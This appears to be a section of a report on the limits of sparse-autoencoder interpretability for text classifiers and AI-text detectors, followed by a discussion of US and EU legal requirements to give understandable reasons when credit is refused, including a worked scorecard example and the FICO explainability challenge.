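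The translated detector correctly attributed a human summary of peer reviews to a person, partly because of features described as words ending in "logist" or "surgeon" and as the actions of characters in fiction, even though the text is about machine learning. The largest contribution, −1.26, came from a feature for "academic peer review feedback context", so the detector seems to have counted the subject of the text as a sign of human authorship. Readers can see these problems in the list of features, but couldn't see them from a score of 8% alone. They still can't tell from the list whether the descriptions are wrong or the features respond to something odd in the text.

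### Do sparse autoencoders add anything?

Dugan and colleagues did not train a linear classifier directly on the original Gemma model's embeddings, so it is unclear whether the good results on unfamiliar texts come from the sparse autoencoders or from leaving the language model unchanged.

Kantamneni and colleagues made this comparison with a larger Gemma model on 113 other tasks. In each task, a classifier answered a yes/no question about a text, such as whether a headline had been on the front page. For each task, they picked the 16 or 128 autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes, trained a logistic regression on them, and compared it with five standard methods that used the embeddings directly. The autoencoder features did best on only 2.2% of the tasks.

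The researchers then tested whether adding the autoencoder to a list of methods would help someone who tries each one and keeps whichever does best on data held back from training. It was chosen for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. The autoencoder did not help when there were few training examples or one class was rare, and it did worse than plain logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

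On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, the autoencoder features often generalised worse than a linear classifier on the embeddings. One task was to recognise sentences that contain the phrase "living room". A feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. When they checked the phrase in 15 other languages, the feature was most active in English and inactive in French. The description was accurate for the English texts but omitted the feature's dependence on language.

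This seems to contradict the results for AI-text detectors because the two studies compared their features with different classifiers. Dugan and colleagues used a network whose weights had all changed during training, while Kantamneni and colleagues used a simple classifier on the same unchanged embeddings. The most likely explanation for both results is that the original model's embeddings generalise well, with or without an autoencoder.

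The AI-text detectors also differ in using each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the embedding of the text's last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried using the highest values, autoencoder features outperformed ordinary classifiers on 19.6% of 60 tasks. That share fell to 8.7% when they also let the ordinary classifiers use the whole text.

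So the case for using sparse autoencoders in a detector has to rest on readability, and Dugan and colleagues accept this. A linear classifier on embeddings assigns weights to many numbers that mean nothing to people. With an autoencoder, an auditor can examine about 100 separate features, which is an advantage if their descriptions are right.

Kantamneni and colleagues found that some descriptions were plainly wrong. A language model had described one feature as "names of researchers and scientific authors", but the feature recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989. In each of three tasks, they also had a language model judge from the descriptions which of eight features were irrelevant, and removed those. This raised the AUC on unfamiliar texts by 0.024 and 0.052 in two tasks but lowered it by 0.077 in the third. The researchers' explanation for the drop was that the third task needed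 all eight features.

### Comparing the features with human concepts

Most text features have no correct answer to compare a description with. Descriptions are easier to check for bird photographs, because people have already labelled these with concepts such as "striped belly". In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of image networks. For each concept, they looked for the feature, or combination of up to three features, that was active on the photographs labelled with that concept.

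Combinations of features matched the labels better than single features did. An autoencoder may split "striped belly" into one feature for stripes and another for bellies, and neither alone picks out the right birds. But every autoencoder did much worse than a linear classifier trained on the labels. The embeddings therefore contain the information, and the autoencoders only partly recover it as features that match the concepts people use.

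A feature can also match a label by coincidence. For instance, a feature that matches "striped" may respond to branches if striped birds usually sit on them. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of photographs that differ in one respect, such as the same bird with a plain and then a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features changed as they should. Larger autoencoders were not reliably better. For one common type, the match with the bird labels improved as the number of features grew from 128 to 2,048, but the response to the edited photographs was best with relatively few features and then got much worse. They recommend autoencoders of moderate size.

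They also tested existing interpretability measures on an autoencoder with random weights, which can't have learned anything. On the bird photographs, two measures of whether each feature has a single meaning barely distinguished the random autoencoder from the trained ones. An automatic score therefore needs checking before anyone relies on it. These results are for images, where concepts such as a striped belly are easy to define, and they may not apply to writing style.

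### The coffee feature and the coffin

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examines features of Llama 3.1, an open language model from Meta, and the descriptions another language model wrote for them. Some of the descriptions fit well. A feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese, and was more active the more closely a sentence related to coffee. When the researchers amplified it, the model named coffee as its favourite drink instead of a margarita.

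At a later layer they found another feature with nearly the same description, "references to coffee". It was active on both "coffee shop" and "coffin", because it responds to the letters "coff". To confirm this, they suppressed the feature and had the model continue a sentence about a funeral. The model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". A feature for Morocco also responded to other words with the letters "mor", and one for exposure to hazards was just as active on a camera's exposure setting.

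Ronge and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often descriptions fail. They argue that even a few easily found failures should worry anyone who wants to use the method where safety matters. The examples also show why a high score is only limited evidence that a description is right. Coffee comes up far more often than coffins, so a sample of 50 texts could easily include no coffins, and "references to coffee" would then get a perfect score.

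### What happened when people looked

People have rarely tested such features themselves. In Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, five PhD students who work on interpretability used a new tool to examine a classifier that sorts news articles into four subjects. The autoencoder had 6,144 features, of which eight could be active at any token. For each feature, the tool shows examples of text that activate it and how the classifier labelled those articles, but no written description. Users can also type their own test sentences.

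The students spent 30 minutes exploring the classifier. They liked the tool and found it useful to rank features by how often the classifier was wrong when each feature was active. But they could not work out what some features meant, and others did not respond as expected to test sentences. One reason was that a feature's value at a word depends on the rest of the article, including parts the tool did not show, so a student who copied a highlighted snippet into the box could see a different result. One participant thought the autoencoders themselves were not very good.

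This was a small pilot study of the tool, and Kerrigan and colleagues did not measure whether the students could recognise a feature or predict the classifier's output. Still, all five students were specialists, and some had trouble even with the examples in front of them. People who read a detector's report about a student's essay will usually have less training, and will see a one-line description that no person has checked.

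### A change of priorities

Anthropic did much of the early work on sparse autoencoders for language models, and its interpretability team was still developing new versions in June 2026, when *Circuits Updates* (2026) described them as "a valuable tool". Other researchers have shifted their focus. Neel Nanda, a co-author of the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, said in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that his team at Google DeepMind had moved to a "more pragmatic vision" of the field, with tasks that researchers can test on today's models and that are relevant to AI safety.

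## Credit refusals: laws that require understandable reasons

Since the 1970s, US law has required lenders to give specific reasons to applicants they refuse. At that time, lenders scored applicants on a short list of human-defined features. The requirement is much harder to meet when the strongest feature is one that a network has learned.

### What a US lender must disclose

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion, national origin and age. Regulation B, which implements the act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must state its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The reasons must be specific, so it is not enough to say that the applicant did not reach the lender's qualifying score.

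The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer credit, publishes an official interpretation of these rules. According to its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. The rules set no maximum number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

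The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the notice, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. She may learn which factor counted but not why, like the screeners who saw that missing birth dates lowered a child's score.

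A second law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the lender has used a credit report. The lender must then disclose any credit score it used and generally up to four key factors that lowered it. The lender must still give the reasons required by ECOA, because the factors that lowered the score may not be the ones that led to the refusal.

### From lost points to reasons

A traditional scorecard gives points for each factor and adds them up. In this invented example, the lender approves anyone with at least 180 points, and the applicant has 150:

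| Factor | Her value | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments in two years | None | 55 | 45 | 50 |
| Share of card limits in use | 85% | 15 | 40 | 45 |
| Age of oldest account | 1 year | 20 | 34 | 54 |
| Credit applications in six months | 4 | 20 | 30 | 35 |
| Time at current address | 6 years | 40 | 33 | 36 |
| Total | | 150 | 182 | 220 |

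The CFPB's interpretation describes two ways to choose the reasons. The first is to find the factors on which she scores furthest below applicants who only just passed: her use of her card limits (25 points lower), the age of her oldest account (14) and her recent applications (10). The second is to compare her with all applicants. This gives the same three factors, but with the age of her oldest account first (34 points lower), then her use of her card limits (30) and her recent applications (15). The CFPB accepts either method, or any other that gives substantially similar results.

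These reasons are useful to her. If she pays off enough of her card debt to earn 45 points for that factor instead of 15, her total will be 180. She can also check the facts, and may find that her credit report still shows the old balance on a card she paid off months ago.

### The same applicant with a learned feature

Suppose the lender adds a network that condenses a year of her bank transactions into an embedding. A real embedding might have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. The first is worth 10 points per unit and the second 4. Compared with applicants who just passed, she is 4 units lower on the first number and level on the second, so she loses 40 points, all on the first. Her other shortfalls stay the same.

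The usual method now gives four reasons: the first number in the embedding (40 points), her card limits (25), her oldest account (14) and her recent applications (10). The top reason is accurate, but she can't check it or do anything about it.

The ranking is also partly arbitrary. An engineer could replace the two numbers with their sum, worth 7 points per unit, and their difference, worth 3. Every applicant would get the same score, because 7(x + y) + 3(x − y) = 10x + 4y. But this applicant would be 4 units lower on both, so she would lose 28 points on the sum and 12 on the difference. Her top four reasons would then be the sum, her card limits, her oldest account and the difference. Her recent applications would drop off the list, although the decision hasn't changed. An engineer could combine the scorecard's factors in the same way, but would have no reason to, since the original factors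 already mean something.

The lender could merge the two numbers into one line, much as Sibyl merged several features about a child's age. The line "Transaction history: 40 points lower" would be true however the engineer arranged the numbers, but the applicant still couldn't tell from it whether the problem was overdrafts, irregular pay or the shops she uses.

To give a more specific reason, the lender could delete one kind of transaction at a time and run the network again. If her score rose by 30 points without her payments to a pawn shop, those payments would be a plausible reason. But the effect of a payment may depend on the rest of her history, and a year without any rent or groceries would be unlike anything in the network's training data. Another explanation method might also blame different transactions, as happened with the jet taggers.

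### Two circulars, both withdrawn

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons for refusing credit. The Bureau wrote that a lender's "lack of understanding of its own methods" is no defence. A footnote adds that methods for explaining a black-box model after the fact only approximate the model, so the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

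The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addresses inaccurate or vague reasons. The Bureau supplies sample forms with a checklist of common reasons, but a lender may not simply tick the closest one. If a model refuses people because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be acceptable, even if the lender regards profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops would probably have to name the type of shop or goods, since "purchasing history" is too vague. In a similar case in 2008, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the lender CompuCredit had limited credit lines because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

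By that standard, "transaction history" would not be an adequate reason for the applicant in the example. But the CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* shows no later reinstatement. They were among 67 documents that the Bureau withdrew while it reviewed its guidance. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final."

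Lenders must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons after the withdrawal. The circulars were statements of policy that created no legal duties, and most of their argument came from ECOA, Regulation B and the official interpretation. The Bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the main changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* do not concern refusal notices. A copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on August 24, 2026, still contains the sample forms. However, the withdrawal removed the regulator's explicit view on black boxes and approximate explanations, so a lender has more room to argue that an unvalidated explanation is good enough.

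### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes an important decision about them. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score counts as such a decision if another company "draws strongly" on it. The Court of Justice of the EU ruled this in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. An agency then can't avoid the requirement by saying that it only calculates the score and someone else makes the decision.

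In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the EU considered what the information must contain, in a case known as Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit standing as insufficient. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

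The Court of Justice of the EU's judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025) requires the company to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can tell which of her personal data it used and how. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or a court. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) notes that the authority or court then weighs the two sides' interests.

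For the applicant in the example, such a statement might be, "If you had used less than 30% of your card limits, we would have approved you." A lender can produce these statements even for a black box by changing the inputs and running the model again, without naming any learned feature. The Court's suggestion may therefore be easier to follow with an embedding than the American rule. But image classifiers can change their answer after tiny, meaningless changes to a photograph, and a network that takes in transactions might do the same. The lender could then truthfully tell the applicant that she would have passed if three of her payments had been a few cents larger, but this would give her nothing to challenge.

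Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most uses the act lists as high-risk, which include assessing people's creditworthiness but not detecting fraud. The lender must provide the explanation, even if an employee made the final decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so in credit it should mainly affect decisions where a loan officer relies on a score.

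The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems (Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III) to December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The rest of the act became generally applicable on August 2, 2026, so Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, has formally applied since then. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could therefore argue that it owes nobody an Article 86 explanation before December 2027. Until a court or regulator settles the point, a refused applicant can rely more safely on the GDPR.

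### The FICO challenge

If readable models predicted repayment as well as black boxes, lenders could meet all these requirements at little cost. In 2018, FICO, the company behind the best-known US credit score, ran a contest on predicting repayment. Together with Google and several universities, it released anonymised data on about 10,000 people who had applied for a line of credit secured on their home. Contestants had to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on payments within two years. The organisers expected teams to build a black box and then explain it.

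Rudin's team at Duke submitted a readable model instead. It sorts the features into ten groups, such as those about late payments, calculates a risk score for each group, and combines the ten scores into one. Someone can follow a prediction by finding the groups with the highest risk and then looking at the features inside them. The team found the model about as accurate as the black boxes they tried. FICO gave the team a special award. The main prize went to researchers at IBM, who entered a short set of readable rules.

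This supports Rudin's side of the dispute over accuracy and readability, but it provides little evidence about learned features. Contestants received 23 features drawn from credit reports, such as the number of recent credit inquiries, and never saw the raw records. The contest therefore compared ways of combining human-defined features, and could not show what a network might have learned from the raw records. One of the 23 features was a combined risk estimate from an outside source, so even the readable models depended partly on a number whose origin users could not inspect.

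### What lenders stand to gain

Lenders have two main arguments for learned features. Better predictions let them approve more people for the same losses, and new kinds of data let them assess people with thin credit files (few or no records of past borrowing). Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, made a version of the second argument in a 2023 speech. According to ICBA's *Fed's Barr* (2023), he thought AI could use alternative data to widen access to credit, but warned that it could also perpetuate existing disparities.

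The applicant in the example loses 14 points because her oldest account is a year old. If she has paid her rent on time for six years, her bank transactions contain good evidence that she pays what she owes, but the scorecard doesn't use it.

But this argument supports using new data, not necessarily using an embedding. A person could define a feature such as "months of rent paid on time in the last two years" and give it points. The applicant would understand it, and could object if the lender had not counted a payment she made in cash. The case for an embedding depends on how much accuracy it adds over good features of this kind calculated from the same transactions. A lender could measure that by training both kinds of model on the same customers. It could also study the network for ideas about what to measure, as physicists did with jets.

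Accuracy is hardest to measure for the people lenders most want to reach. A lender finds out whether someone repays only if it lends to them, so its records contain few outcomes for applicants whom the old scorecard refused. The pneumonia data had a similar gap for asthma patients treated at home. A lender could fill the gap in its records by approving a small random sample of applicants it would normally refuse and accepting the losses.

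A lender might also hope to avoid the problem by using the learned model only as a second chance for people who fail the scorecard. The CFPB's interpretation covers a similar arrangement, in which an employee reviews applicants with borderline scores. If the employee refuses credit, the reasons must come from both stages. By analogy, someone who failed both the scorecard and the learned model would be entitled to reasons from the learned model as well.

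### Finding errors in the data

Readable features help applicants find mistakes only if applicants can also see the data behind those features. From January 1, 2027, Colorado will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them and to let them correct inaccuracies, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The bank would have to show five values for the scorecard, but it could be a thousand transactions for the embedding. The applicant could check every transaction and still not know which ones mattered, or whether correcting one would change the decision.

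A refused borrower's rights also depend on where the lender got its data. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of a lender that refuses a borrower after checking her rental history. If that record was part of a consumer report, the lender must name the company that supplied it, so she knows where to send a correction.

### Stand-ins for protected traits

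A model can discriminate without receiving anyone's race or religion if another feature carries the same information. A postcode or a list of the shops someone uses can stand in for race where neighbourhoods are segregated. The ABA Banking Journal's *Fed's Barr highlights digital redlining risk resulting from AI tools* (2023) reports that, in his 2023 speech, Barr gave the example of advertisers who choose their audience by a characteristic "correlated with protected characteristics". According to PYMNTS, the Federal Reserve warned in November 2026 that rent and employment records could also serve as proxies.

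Those are human-defined features, and the same warning applies to the idea of counting rent payments, which would help the applicant in the example. A feature with a readable name can still be unfair, but an auditor knows what to test. For example, the auditor can compare how often members of each group have a rental record, then remove the feature and measure how the approval rates and the accuracy change. This still involves some guesswork because, outside mortgage lending, US lenders generally may not ask about race and have to estimate it.

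With an embedding, the auditor could train a simple classifier to predict an applicant's group from its numbers. Success would show that the embedding contains this information, but not that the credit score uses it. With any model, the auditor could compare approval rates to see whether one group is approved less often. But the auditor can't easily separate the part of the embedding that reflects someone's finances from the part that reflects their background, since both may be spread over the same numbers.

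US lenders now have less legal reason to look for unequal effects. The April 2026 amendment to Regulation B removed all references to "disparate impact", the doctrine that a neutral rule can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. Greenberg Traurig adds that it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of the law. Two organisations sued over the amendment in October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

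### Must a sufficient reason be faithful?

American law requires the reasons a lender states to be factors that the model actually scored, so the lender cannot lawfully cite a familiar factor that played no part in the decision. But the lender need not say in which direction each factor affected the score or explain how the factors combine. The EU Court's requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied" goes further, although a simplified explanation may still satisfy it.

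The limited kind works well for a scorecard, where each factor has its own points, but less well for a black box, even one with readable inputs. Suppose a model refuses anyone who uses more than 80% of their card limits, and also anyone whose oldest account is less than two years old, and an applicant fails on both counts. A lender that changes one factor at a time would get a refusal each time, and might wrongly conclude that neither factor mattered. If the notice named only her card use, she could pay off her cards and be refused again.

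Applicants can't test for this because they don't have the model. A regulator could ask the lender to take a sample of refused applicants, improve all the factors named in each notice, and run the model again. If most would still be refused, the notices have left out something important. A lender that wants to describe part of an embedding as "irregular income" would have to pass the same test. It would need a rule for calculating how irregular someone's income is, and would then have to show that applicants with steadier pay but otherwise similar transactions get better scores.
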